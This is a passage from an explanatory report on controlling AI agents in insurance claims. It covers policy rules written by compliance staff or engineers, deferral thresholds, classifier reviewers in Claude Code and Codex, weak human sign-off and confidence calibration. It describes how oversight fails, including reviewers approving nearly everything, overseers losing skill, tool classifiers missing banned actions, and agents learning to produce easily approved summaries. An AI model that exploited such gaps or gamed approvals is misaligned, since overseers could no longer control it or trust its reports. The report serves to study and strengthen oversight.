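Fowler acknowledges that his evidence is thin. He had seen only a few such projects and calls himself "not a statistically valid sample". He also grants that spreadsheets are a big exception, because businesses everywhere rely on formulas written by people who aren't programmers. Some of his colleagues had also built a system that let business staff write rules, and the staff liked using it. He says the effort lies in building good editing, testing and debugging tools around such a system. AWS has now built many of these tools, so his objection may be weaker against AgentCore than against the products of 2009.

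Fowler proposes code that business people can read but programmers write. The officer might draft a rule and check the result, while the programmers test it on real data and make it robust. He would also avoid most rules-engine products and have a team build a small engine for a narrow purpose, so he only partly agrees with OPA's users. A reply to Fowler on SmartData Collective accepts that readable rules bring the broadest value, but says the greatest benefit comes when business users edit the rules themselves. Both sides want the compliance officer to understand the stored rule, but they disagree over whether the officer may put it into force without an engineer.

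### A model should learn or judge when to ask

Whether officers or engineers write the rules, they have to foresee which cases will need a person. Researchers working on *learning to defer* try to work this out from data instead. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), who introduced the term in *Predict Responsibly*, argue that the choice should depend on the person's strengths and weaknesses as well as the model's confidence. In their example, a model that is poor at detecting melanoma without pigment should normally pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide despite its low confidence.

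The insurer could face the same problem. Suppose it receives 100 foreign dental invoices and 100 storm claims. Its model gets 80% of the dental invoices and 92% of the storm claims right and reports its confidence accurately, while its reviewers get 70% and 99% right:

| Who decides | Dental invoices right | Storm claims right | Total right (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.90 | 70 (reviewers) | 92 (model) | 162 |
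| Reviewers alone | 70 | 99 | 169 |
| Model alone | 80 | 92 | 172 |
| Learned deferral | 80 (model) | 99 (reviewers) | 179 |

In this invented case, the threshold does worse than the model alone or the reviewers alone because it sends reviewers the invoices they are bad at instead of the storm claims they are good at.

To find the better split, Madras and colleagues train the model to minimise the loss of the whole system:

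total loss = Σ [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × person's loss]

The sum runs over all cases, and s is 1 when a case goes to a person and 0 when the model decides. An older method, rejection learning, replaces the person's loss with a fixed penalty for every case the model hands to a person. Madras and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent if the person's loss is the same in every case. An insurer that uses a single confidence threshold in effect assumes this of its reviewers.

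In their experiments, learning to defer made the combined decisions more accurate and less biased, but they simulated the human decision-makers because real data were hard to obtain. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) develops the method further by training two functions, one that predicts the answer and one that decides whether the model or the expert should give it. To use either method, a company needs records of how its own reviewers, or people like them, decide different kinds of cases. Those records can go out of date, a problem *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses.

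*Act or Escalate?* (2026) calculates how much the confidence an agent needs to act without asking a person should rise with the cost of a mistake. If asking costs c and a wrong action costs w, an agent that acts with a probability p of being right has an expected loss of (1 − p) × w. It should ask when that loss is more than c, which means when p is below 1 − c/w. If a review costs €20, the threshold is 0.90 for a €200 payment and 0.9995 for a €40,000 payment. The insurer's uniform threshold of 0.90 is therefore right only where a mistake costs ten times as much as a review.

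This formula assumes the person is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which concerns AI agents that can pass a task up to a senior agent, drops that assumption. When the junior agent has finished its work, the threshold is q − c/w, where q is the probability that the senior agent gets the answer right. Earlier in the task the threshold is higher, because finishing the remaining steps costs money. If the insurer's reviewers were right 95% of the time, the threshold would fall to 0.85 for the €200 payment and about 0.95 for the €40,000 one.

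A €40,000 payment with a confidence of 0.97 would then go out without human approval, although the insurer's €5,000 rule requires it. The formula assumes that the reviewer's judgement replaces the model's, but an approver who also sees the model's recommendation might do better than either alone. Even so, the formula gives defenders of the €5,000 rule a reason to show that approvers improve on the model. The compliance officer is still needed to decide how heavily to weigh a wrongful refusal, including the harm to the customer, because training data can't determine that.

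Makers of programming agents have let a second model judge each risky action. Claude Code used to ask its users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these requests led to "approval fatigue", with users no longer paying close attention to what they approved. In auto mode, a classifier checks actions before they run.

A written rule can't easily decide when a person should step in. A rule such as "Ask before deleting files" interrupts a programmer over every temporary file but misses a harmless-looking command that uploads customer data. A classifier model that sees both the task and the command has at least a chance of telling the difference. Anthropic still kept written rules. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, they apply before the classifier, except for allow rules so broad that they would let an agent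 run any code without the classifier checking it. Anthropic also claims that auto mode matched or outperformed human approval in its tests.

OpenAI has a similar feature for Codex, its programming agent. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do little damage. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that when Codex needs to go beyond the sandbox, a separate agent reviews the request together with recent context. If the reviewer refuses, Codex has to find a safer way or ask the user. OpenAI calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox's limits stay the same.

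OpenAI reports that sessions with this feature stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval, and that the reviewing agent approves around 99% of the requests it receives. These figures measure how much work the feature saves, but not how many of the approved actions a careful person would have stopped. Such a reviewer would also be a problem for the insurer, because a language model may give a different answer when an auditor reruns an old claim.

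### Human sign-off is a weak safeguard

Ben Green (2021), now a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms because a person is supposed to catch the mistakes. In his view, this creates a false sense of security that lets vendors and agencies "shirk accountability for algorithmic harms".

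The insurer's approval rule for refusals shows how this could happen. Suppose the model refuses 10,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and approvers with 16 minutes per case catch 20 of the errors. The other 80 customers still lose money they were owed, and each of those refusals has an approver's name in the log. The insurer chose the model and set the workload, but it can point to the person who signed. Without the approval step, it might have had to show that the model was fit to refuse claims.

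Green himself notes in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that overseers work to tight schedules and have many cases to review. The Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) quotes him warning companies as well as policymakers against presenting even "meaningful" human involvement as "an antidote to algorithmic harms".

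Green proposes replacing the rule that a person must sign with institutional oversight in two stages. An agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public then reviews this justification through a democratic process, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only if the public approves the justification. The second stage doesn't transfer easily to an insurer, which has no electorate, although a supervisor could take on part of the public's role. The first stage does transfer, so the insurer would have to measure how many wrong refusals its approvers catch before relying on them.

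Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that overseeing AI makes people worse at overseeing it. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation that the more a system does on its own, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to step in. People overseeing agents also have to follow long chains of steps that go by faster than they can read. They get used to clicking "approve", and as they stop doing the underlying work, they lose the knowledge they would need to spot a mistake.

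Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could make matters worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well and use it in training. Tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so the agent learns to produce more of them, which further discourages close reading. They present this as a risk, without an experiment that demonstrates the full loop.

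Unlike Green, they concentrate on repairing the approver's job. Several of their proposals would fit the insurer:

- Approvers record their own decision before they see the model's recommendation.
- The insurer plants refusals that it knows to be wrong among the real ones, and gives approvers a break or retraining if they miss them.
- Software flags approvers whose review times fall while their approval rate stays the same.
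- Approvers regularly handle claims without AI, take enforced breaks and have no targets for the number of cases they clear.
- Nobody approves a decision from which they benefit.

Some of these measures amount to monitoring employees, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could misuse the data to judge performance. They also concede that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

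Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They say that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. Others expect better explanations to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but say that a tired approver may not read an explanation, and that a wrong one can make a bad decision look sound. Their position paper draws on earlier studies and doesn't test whether the proposals work in combination.

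### The facts in dispute

A company can combine these approaches, as Anthropic does when it runs written rules ahead of a classifier. But it has to decide which to rely on, and that choice depends largely on empirical questions.

The choice between compliance staff and engineers depends mainly on how often people who don't program save a rule that differs from the one they meant, and whether they notice. Review by engineers mostly adds delay if these mistakes are rare, but may be worth the delay if they are common, unless engineers misread the law just as often.

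The insurer's 0.90 rule and the formula in *Act or Escalate?* both depend on confidence scores that match how often the model is right. If the model overstates its confidence by 0.05, a threshold of 0.90 lets through decisions that have only an 85% chance of being right. A learned deferral rule can partly correct for this, but only with enough data on past mistakes.

Everyone except the critics of human oversight relies on the reviewer or approver to catch errors at some point. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, suggests that the outcome depends on when a person steps in and who makes that decision. Staff who took over after a customer had already become upset did much less to restore the quality of service. Those who stepped in on their own initiative, before the algorithm prompted them, resolved problems effectively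 and partly repaired the customer's mood. Because they chose these chats themselves, their selection may explain some of the difference. Still, none of the insurer's rules lets a claims handler step in unasked.

The insurer also has to know whether an approval step meets its legal duties. The law may require a step even if it catches few errors, and a court may find a step inadequate even if it meets the software's requirements. All of these approaches also assume that the decisions that matter pass through the engine or the model that replaces it. Who wrote the rules makes little difference if an agent can cause harm through actions that never reach the enforcement point.

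## Whether people who do not program write the rules they mean

The argument for letting compliance staff write rules depends on the saved rules matching what the staff mean. A saved rule can differ from the intended one if an officer combines conditions wrongly, a language model mistranslates a correct sentence, or a word in the rule, such as "delete", does not cover the tool that does the deleting.

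### Mistakes in logic

Much of the evidence on rules written by non-programmers comes from smart homes, where people write rules of the form "if this happens, then do that", which researchers call trigger-action programming. *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015) cites an earlier experiment in which people could correctly create a given set of rules about 80% of the time. If that rate applied to each rule separately, someone writing the insurer's three rules would get them all right about half the time, and someone writing ten would do so about one time in nine.

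Huang and Cakmak tested whether people understood what such rules would do. They distinguish an event, which happens at one moment ("the doorbell rings"), from a state, which lasts ("it is raining"). In their first study, 60 people recruited online read rules and explained when the action would start. When the trigger was an event, 76% of the answers were "as soon as it occurs". When it was a state, only 37% were "as soon as it begins", and many people thought the action could start at any time while the state lasted.

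In the second study, 42 people built rules for behaviours that the researchers described. About half had never programmed, and most of the others had done so only a little. Three of the tasks produced telling mistakes:

- **An email on days when you get to work on time, by 9:00.** Half the participants wrote "If I arrive at work and it turns 9:00 am". This rule needs two events to happen at the same instant, so it would almost never run, and it would miss anyone who arrived early. Only 12 people wrote a correct rule.
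- **Heating that stays off unless it is cold outside.** 33 people wrote a rule to turn the heating on, but only six also wrote one to turn it off again.
- **An email if someone is in the house during working hours.** 30 people got this right. Eight left out the hours, so they would get emails about their own movements in the evening.

The insurer's €5,000 rule avoids the first kind of confusion because the engine checks each payment when an agent or program requests it. But the officer might also write "if a customer comes under investigation for fraud, hold payments", meaning every payment while the investigation lasts. Software that treats the start of the investigation as an event might hold only the payments pending that day. The officer could also make the heating mistake with a rule that requires approval for all claims from a flooded region, because the officer has to remember to remove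 it when the flood is over.

Better wording can help. According to *Language and Temporal Aspects* (2023), Huang and Cakmak suggested "when" for events and "while" for states, and Zancanaro et al. (2022) found in an observational study that these words helped people tell the two apart. But people can misunderstand the words even after someone explains them. In *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) taught 30 people the difference and then asked them to repair faulty rules in a simulated house. Ten of them worked on five tasks each without special tools. Half of the ten found a completely correct repair in the easiest task, and at most two did in each of the other four.

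In 21 of these 50 sessions, the participant misunderstood what "if", "while" or "then" did in a rule, and none of those sessions ended in a completely correct repair. Some people added "while the clock is 10pm" to a rule because they wanted it to run at 10pm as well, but with that condition the rule could almost never run. Others thought that a condition added to one rule would restrict all the rules. An officer with the same misunderstanding might add "only if the record is complete" to one of the insurer's Cedar permits and leave a second permit that allows the same payment without a complete record.

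Faulty rules are also hard to spot by reading. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) describes a study in which 153 people read ready-made rules, half of which contained one of ten kinds of bug. For most kinds of bug, people predicted a rule's behavior less accurately when the bug was present.

How often people make mistakes depends heavily on the rule. In a survey listed in the US National Science Foundation's online repository, 447 people wrote policies for smart homes. Over 90% wrote a suitable policy in some scenarios, and nobody did in others, so an average such as 80% doesn't predict how an officer will do with any particular rule.

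Novices made significantly fewer mistakes with AutoTap, a system in which they state what should always or never be true and software works out the triggers. "No refusal without human approval" is a rule of this kind, so it may be easier to get right than the smart-home rules suggest.

### Finding gaps and overlaps

Software can find some logical mistakes without knowing what the officer intended. Suppose the insurer's officer decides to lower the approval limit from €5,000 to €3,000 and raise the confidence threshold from 0.90 to 0.95. The insurer uses a table in which only one row may match each case, so both numbers appear in several rows, and the officer misses some of them. The four rows for payments now look like this:

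| Row | Confidence | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | below 0.90 | up to €3,000 | ask (review) |
| B | below 0.90 | above €3,000 | ask (review and approval) |
| C | 0.95 or more | up to €5,000 | allow |
| D | 0.90 or more | above €3,000 | ask (approval) |

To check the table, a program can take every number in it and use these numbers to divide the possible cases into blocks. Confidence has two cut-offs (0.90 and 0.95) and the amount has two (€3,000 and €5,000), which makes nine blocks. All the cases in a block match the same rows, so the program only has to test one case from each:

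| Confidence | Up to €3,000 | Above €3,000, up to €5,000 | Above €5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.90 | A | B | B |
| 0.90 to just under 0.95 | **no row** | D | D |
| 0.95 or more | C | **C and D** | D |

The empty block is a gap. A payment of €800 with a confidence of 0.93 matches no row, so the customer gets no money if the table's default is "deny". The block with two rows is an overlap. A payment of €4,000 with a confidence of 0.97 matches one row that allows it and another that requires approval.

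Ten conditions with three ranges each would produce 59,049 blocks, too many for an officer to check by hand but not for a computer. Similar checks exist for rules in other forms. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) write policies in Datalog, a logic language first developed for querying databases. They note that software can search such a policy for contradictions and redundant rules before anyone uses it, although the search isn't always complete when rules refer back to themselves.

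However, the table contains a third mistake that this check can't find. A €4,000 payment with a confidence of 0.92 should go to a reviewer because 0.92 is below the new threshold. But the payment matches only row D, which requires approval but no review. The check reports no problem because exactly one row matches. To find this mistake, the officer would have to compare the table with the intended policy.

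### From a policy document to Cedar

Language models can now translate whole policy documents into formal rules. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, describe a method that gives a model an agent's instructions, a list of its tools and a written policy. The process has four steps:

1. Software turns the tool descriptions into a schema, a list of the names and fields that a rule may use.
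2. A language model drafts rules in Cedar.
3. A "hard critic", which is ordinary software, checks the drafts for syntax errors, names that aren't in the schema, contradictions and rules that can never have any effect.
4. A "soft critic", which is another language model, judges whether the rules match the meaning of the original text.

The model revises its draft after feedback from the critics. Mondl and colleagues tested the result on recorded runs from MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents work with electronic medical records. An earlier research team, Hong and colleagues, had written a policy of 88 rules for these agents and programmed 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues generated Cedar rules from the same policy and added some restrictions from the earlier team's code, which a second language model had transcribed. They then replayed the recorded runs to see which ones the Cedar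 rules would block:

| Recorded runs | Broke one of the 23 hand-coded rules | Blocked by the Cedar rules | Blocked among runs that tried to change a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks, no guardrails | 39.0% | 30.3% | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary tasks, hand-coded guardrails | 0% | 55.7% | 85 of 86 |
| Adversarial tasks, no guardrails | 78.0% | 72.0% | 34 of 34 |
| Adversarial tasks, hand-coded guardrails | 0% | 85.7% | 32 of 32 |

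Mondl and colleagues emphasise that the runs with hand-coded guardrails broke none of the 23 rules, yet the Cedar rules blocked more than half of the ordinary runs. They take this as a sign that the generated policy covers much more of the document.

The last column suggests a less favorable explanation, because the Cedar rules blocked almost every attempt to change a record, even in ordinary tasks, where changing a record is often the agent's job. A single rule that banned all changes would have done about as well. Many of the blocks may still be correct, since the written policy requires the agent to get confirmation before changing anything. MedAgentBench has no safety policy, so the recorded agents may never have asked. But the experiment measured how much the rules blocked, not whether an agent could still do its work under them. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch off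 protections that are too strict.

The runs without guardrails also show that the Cedar rules missed some violations. By the earlier team's count, 117 of the 300 ordinary runs (39.0%) broke a rule, but the Cedar rules blocked only 91. If both counts cover the same runs, the Cedar rules missed at least 26 of the runs that broke a rule. None of those 26 could have tried to change a record, because the Cedar rules blocked every run that did. Cedar can block an agent's tool calls but not a wrong or forbidden answer it gives in conversation.

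Other results also suggest that generated policies omit necessary rules. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, cite a recall of 70.96% for the rules that a language model wrote for AgentSpec, another system for controlling agents. They take this to mean that the model missed nearly 30% of the necessary constraints.

### Why nobody can prove a translation correct

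Palumbo and colleagues built Forge, a system that can also use a language model to translate plain-language policies into Datalog. They formally guarantee that Forge blocks every action the Datalog policy forbids, provided that every relevant action passes through Forge and that it receives accurate facts about what the agent has done. But they say the translation "carries no formal guarantee". The model may omit a clause, add a rule that the text doesn't support or misstate a condition, and Forge will then enforce the wrong policy.

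Proving that the translation is correct would require a precise statement of what the English policy means, which is what the translator is supposed to produce. Palumbo and colleagues therefore check for *coverage* (at least one formal rule represents each requirement in the text) and *faithfulness* (the text justifies each formal rule).

Suppose the insurer's policy is "No refusal without human approval, including partial refusals". The coverage check should find the omission if the Cedar rules mention only full refusals, and the faithfulness check should find the addition if they exempt claims under €100. Palumbo and colleagues also search the translated rules for contradictions and surprising conditions. When a check fails, the original policy may be at fault. For example, the insurer may never have decided whether a reduced payment is a partial refusal, and a translator cannot decide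 that for it.

An agent can still do its work under a carefully translated policy. Palumbo and colleagues translated the written policies of two simulated customer-service departments, an airline's and a shop's, into Datalog and tested three models with and without Forge enforcing them. With Forge, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. These figures reflect the agents' further attempts after Forge blocked an action, which Mondl and colleagues couldn't observe in recorded runs.

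Some sentences have two correct translations. AWS warns customers against conditions of the form "A or B and C". Suppose the officer types "Require approval for payments above €5,000 or to a new account and outside the EU". This could mean either of two rules:

- (above €5,000 or to a new account) and outside the EU
- above €5,000 or (to a new account and outside the EU)

An €8,000 payment to a long-standing account in the same country requires approval under the second rule but not under the first. AWS recommends writing the brackets into the sentence. This works only if the officer notices that the sentence needs them, which takes some of the skill Fowler thought non-programmers lacked.

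### Checking a rule without reading Cedar

An officer who can't read Cedar can still check a draft rule, most simply by having software translate it back into a sentence. The software should work only from the Cedar, since a model that is also given the officer's original sentence may repeat it. If the new sentence reads "under €5,000" and the officer meant "up to €5,000", the officer can see the mistake.

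The officer may not notice it, however. Zhang and colleagues gave 20 of their 30 participants tools that proposed repairs, so they chose a rule instead of writing one. These participants misread words, such as taking "above" for "below" or "open" for "close", in 46 of 100 sessions, compared with one of 50 in the group that worked by hand. The researchers suspect that people read rules less accurately when they haven't written them.

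Choosing a rule was still easier than writing one. Among participants who misunderstood "if", "while" or "then", nobody in the manual group found a completely correct repair, but 26 of 43 sessions with the tools ended in one. This supports products like AWS's, in which a model drafts the rule and the officer approves it. But in ten of the 100 sessions, participants rejected every correct repair they were offered. One rejected the right rule because she thought an extra "while" condition would make it run more often.

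Test cases let the officer check a draft rule without having to interpret it. Before asking for a draft, the officer writes down some cases and the outcome each should have: a payment of exactly €5,000, one of €5,001, a refusal at 0.99 confidence, a payment without a confidence score. Software then runs the draft on them and shows any differences. For the ambiguous sentence about payments outside the EU, the €8,000 domestic payment is the most useful test because its outcome depends on which of the two readings is used. An officer who hasn't noticed the ambiguity may not think of that case, but software could draft both readings, find a payment with a different outcome under each and ask the officer which outcome is right.

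The officer can also replay past decisions. If the new rule would have held 3,000 of last year's claims when the officer expected 300, something is wrong. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello, 2019) reports a study of 15 people in which automatic warnings and a step-by-step simulation helped participants notice and understand problems in their rules.

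But a replay helps only if people use it. Zhang and colleagues' tools could show what would have happened in the house under each proposed repair, and although the interviewers explained this feature in advance, participants used it in only nine of the 100 sessions. The insurer could refuse to activate a rule until the officer has looked at a few of the past decisions it would have changed. Even then, last year's claims may not include the rare case in which the rule fails, so the officer also needs test cases.

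### Matching words to actions

Even if the rule is logically correct and the translation is accurate, the engine still has to match the rule's words to the actions they refer to. An officer who writes "never delete customer records" probably has a tool named "delete_record" in mind, but an agent might also have access to "archive_claim", which erases attachments after 30 days.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether a language model can do this matching. In Yan's system, a user sets a rule for a kind of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. The model reads each tool's name, description and inputs, then labels what the tool can do, what sensitive data it handles and whether it affects other people. A proxy program between the agent and its tools then applies the user's rules.

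Yan collected 538 tools and selected 120, including many that were ambiguous or risky. Three people labelled each one independently and agreed closely. Yan used 20 of the tools to improve the model's instructions and tested it on the other 100. The model's full set of action labels matched the human labels for 69.0% of these tools. It got the main action right for 90.0%, so many of its mistakes concerned secondary actions, which can matter too. For example, if a tool cancels an order and emails the customer, and the model labels it only as deleting, a ban on sending messages won't stop it.

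The model did much better than simpler methods. It matched the human labels exactly for 72.5% of all 120 tools, compared with 43.3% for a program that looked for words such as "delete" in the tool's name or description.

Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The proxy failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have blocked, and it blocked 4% of the tools the rule should have allowed. At that rate, if an insurer's agents had 50 tools that could delete something, about seven would still work after the officer banned deletion.

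Sending uncertain cases to a person helped only a little. When the proxy asked a person about every tool that the model had labelled with low confidence, the share that could run without review fell from 14% to 11%, while unnecessary interruptions rose from 4% to 7%. The model's confidence was below the 0.6 threshold for only three of the 120 tools, and it was confident about most of its mistakes. It was also inconsistent, giving five of ten difficult tools different action labels when Yan had it label each one ten times. Yan concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

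Real performance could be better or worse than this. Yan deliberately chose difficult tools, and most tools are probably easier to label. But the model and the human labellers saw only the descriptions, so the test couldn't detect a tool that does something its description leaves out. Yan also didn't test descriptions written to mislead the model.

An insurer with 30 tools doesn't need a classifier, because the officer and a developer could go through the list together. The developer would check the code to see what each tool does, and the officer would decide which rules should apply to it. Keeping the list up to date is harder. If a rule forbids "delete_record" by name and a supplier later adds "purge_history", the rule doesn't cover the new tool. The insurer should therefore block new tools until someone has classified them, and recheck a tool whenever its supplier changes it.

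### Whether engineers make fewer mistakes

Supporters of no-code tools can reply that engineers write faulty policies too. AWS's documentation, presumably written by people who knew the products well, includes a review rule that samples the wrong pay dates and a private bank example that lets an approval for one trade cover a different one.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants with more programming experience did somewhat better, but the correlation was weak (0.275) and narrowly missed statistical significance. Experience sometimes hindered them. Seven people, six of whom had programmed before, gave up on one task because they wanted to use a loop, a programming feature the rule language didn't have, although a simple rule would have worked. Wang and colleagues say that many formal policy languages require more skill in specifying rules than ordinary developers have.

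Engineers also need time to program rules. The earlier MedAgentBench team programmed only 23 of its 88 rules by hand. Some of the other 65 may be impossible to enforce in code, but a company that relies on engineers for every rule may have to go without many of the rules it wants.

This evidence shows that engineers make mistakes, but not whether they make as many as compliance officers do. Engineers' main advantage may come from habits such as writing tests and having a colleague review each change, which a no-code product could also require of compliance officers.

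None of these studies tested compliance staff. The smart-home participants had little training and nothing at stake, whereas compliance officers work with written rules every day. But an insurer's policy can be far more complicated than a rule for turning on the heating, so compliance officers' error rates could be higher or lower than those in the studies.

A trial with compliance staff could settle much of the dispute. Researchers would have three groups turn the same written policies into rules: officers using a no-code tool, engineers working alone, and officers working with an engineer. Lawyers would agree in advance on the right outcome for several hundred test claims hidden from the participants. The researchers would then count how many claims each group's rules decided wrongly and how many of the mistakes the group had found before activating the rules. Some tasks should involve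 changing existing rules, because an edit that misses one row of a table can do as much damage as a bad new rule. If officers with tests and a compulsory replay did as well as officers working with an engineer, the insurer could let them activate routine changes themselves. If they did much worse, it would be safer for officers to draft the rules and engineers to approve them.

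## Whether a confidence threshold separates right decisions from wrong ones

A correctly written rule such as "send any recommendation below 0.90 to a reviewer" is useful only if the model's wrong recommendations tend to score below 0.90. The engine can't check this, because it only compares the score with the threshold. Whether the insurer can rely on the rule depends on how its software calculates the score and how well the score tracks errors in the insurer's own claims.

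### Where confidence scores come from

A conventional classifier sorts each case into one of a fixed set of classes. It calculates a number for each class, then uses a formula called softmax to convert these numbers into positive values that add up to 1. Developers usually take the highest value as the confidence score. *RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) does this with a program that sorts photographs of steel surfaces into six types of defect. The six values add up to 1 whatever the photograph shows, so the program would also classify a picture of a cat as a type of defect, possibly with a high score.

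A large language model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each one. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, point out that none of these numbers is the probability that the whole answer is correct. Developers have several ways to construct a score for the whole answer:

- **Token probabilities.** Software averages the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. This requires access that many providers don't give. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026), only two of the nine models tested came with these probabilities.
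- **Stated confidence.** The prompt tells the model to add a number, such as 0.9, to its answer.
- **A model as judge.** A separate request asks the same model or another one how likely the answer is to be correct.
- **Agreement.** Software sends the same question several times and counts how many of the answers match. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, asked five times, which cost five times as much. All five answers matched in 89.5% of cases, so nearly nine cases in ten had the top score.
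- **A trained scorer.** Developers collect thousands of answers already marked right or wrong and train a small extra model to predict the mark. It can read the language model's internal values or, if the provider keeps those private, just the question and the answer.

All of these appear in the policy engine's form as a field called "confidence". The compliance officer has to ask a developer which one the field contains, because the same threshold can have very different effects on each.

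### Calibration, ranking and the number of distinct values

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 80% of the recommendations with a score of 0.8 are correct. Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort the cases into bins by score, take the gap between the average score and the actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more cases:

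calibration error = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average score in bin|

Suppose the insurer's model gets 920 of 1,000 claims right and gives each a confidence score of 0.92. The calibration error is zero, but the score is useless for a threshold because any threshold would automate either all 1,000 claims or none.

A threshold also needs a good ranking, meaning that right recommendations tend to score higher than wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right recommendation scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1.0 is perfect. If every right recommendation scored 0.60 and every wrong one 0.55, the AUC would be 1.0 despite very poor calibration. A threshold of 0.58 would then send all the wrong recommendations and none of the right ones to reviewers,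 while the insurer's threshold of 0.90 would send everything.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. In Platt scaling, developers use answers marked right or wrong to fit a curve that converts each old score into a new one without changing the order of the cases. Alves and Vermeersch used it to cut the calibration error of one score from 0.22 to 0.006, while its AUC, a measure of ranking, stayed the same. To improve the ranking, developers need information that the old score doesn't contain.

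A single quality figure can hide this difference. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), breaks down into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error (squared) − resolution + uncertainty

Resolution measures how far the accuracy in each bin differs from the overall accuracy, and uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy. Before Platt scaling, Alves and Vermeersch's best-ranking confidence score had the same Brier score as a constant guess (0.16), because its poor calibration cancelled out its good resolution. Platt scaling lowered the Brier score to 0.09. A vendor who quotes only a Brier score or a calibration error therefore hasn't told the insurer whether a threshold will work.

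The number of distinct scores matters too, because a threshold treats all cases with the same score alike. Suppose 580 of 1,000 claims score exactly 0.95. The rule "review below 0.95" lets all 580 through, and "review below 0.96" sends all 580 to reviewers. If the insurer can review only 200 of them, no threshold will select just 200.

### What three thresholds do to 1,000 claims

Suppose the insurer's staff recheck 1,000 past recommendations and find 80 errors. For simplicity, the table ignores the separate approval rules for refusals and large payments:

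| Threshold | Automated | Errors among them | Automated error rate | Sent to reviewers | Errors among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 850 | 34 | 4.0% | 150 | 46 |
| 0.90 | 700 | 14 | 2.0% | 300 | 66 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 500 | 75 |

This score ranks claims by their likelihood of error fairly well. At a threshold of 0.80, reviewers see 15% of the claims but more than half of the errors. Each further increase in the threshold catches fewer errors per review. Going from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 150 reviews and catches 20 more errors, or one per 7.5 reviews. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 200 reviews and catches nine more, or one per 22 reviews or so.

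With a threshold of 0.90, 98% of the automated claims are right, rather than 90%, because most of them score well above the threshold. The claims closest to it are less reliable. Nine of the 200 that score between 0.90 and 0.95 are wrong, so 95.5% are right. An officer who wants to limit the overall error rate should look at all automated claims, but one deciding whether another review is worth the money should look at those near the threshold.

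### Setting the threshold by cost

If the insurer knows what an error and a review cost, it can calculate the threshold with the cost formula from *Act or Escalate?*. The formula has the same form as Chow's rule (1970), which sets the threshold at 1 − c, where c is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If a wrong decision costs €200 on average and a review costs €8, c is 0.04 and the threshold is 0.96, assuming reviewers never make mistakes.

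The table gives a similar result. At €200 for each automated error and €8 for each review, the 1,000 claims cost €8,000 at a threshold of 0.80, €5,200 at 0.90 and €5,000 at 0.95. Automating everything would cost €16,000 and reviewing everything €8,000. The 0.95 threshold is only slightly cheaper than 0.90, so a different estimate of the cost of an error could reverse their order. If an error cost €150, the totals would be €4,500 at 0.90 and €4,750 at 0.95.

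*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that Chow's rule can be applied without knowing exact probabilities. For a choice between two answers, such as "pay" and "refuse", the rule picks "pay" if its probability is above 1 − c, picks "refuse" if the probability of "pay" is below c, and otherwise leaves the case to a person. If c is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 for "pay" lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8. The insurer therefore only needs to know whether the probability of "pay" for each claim is above 0.8, below 0.2 or in between.

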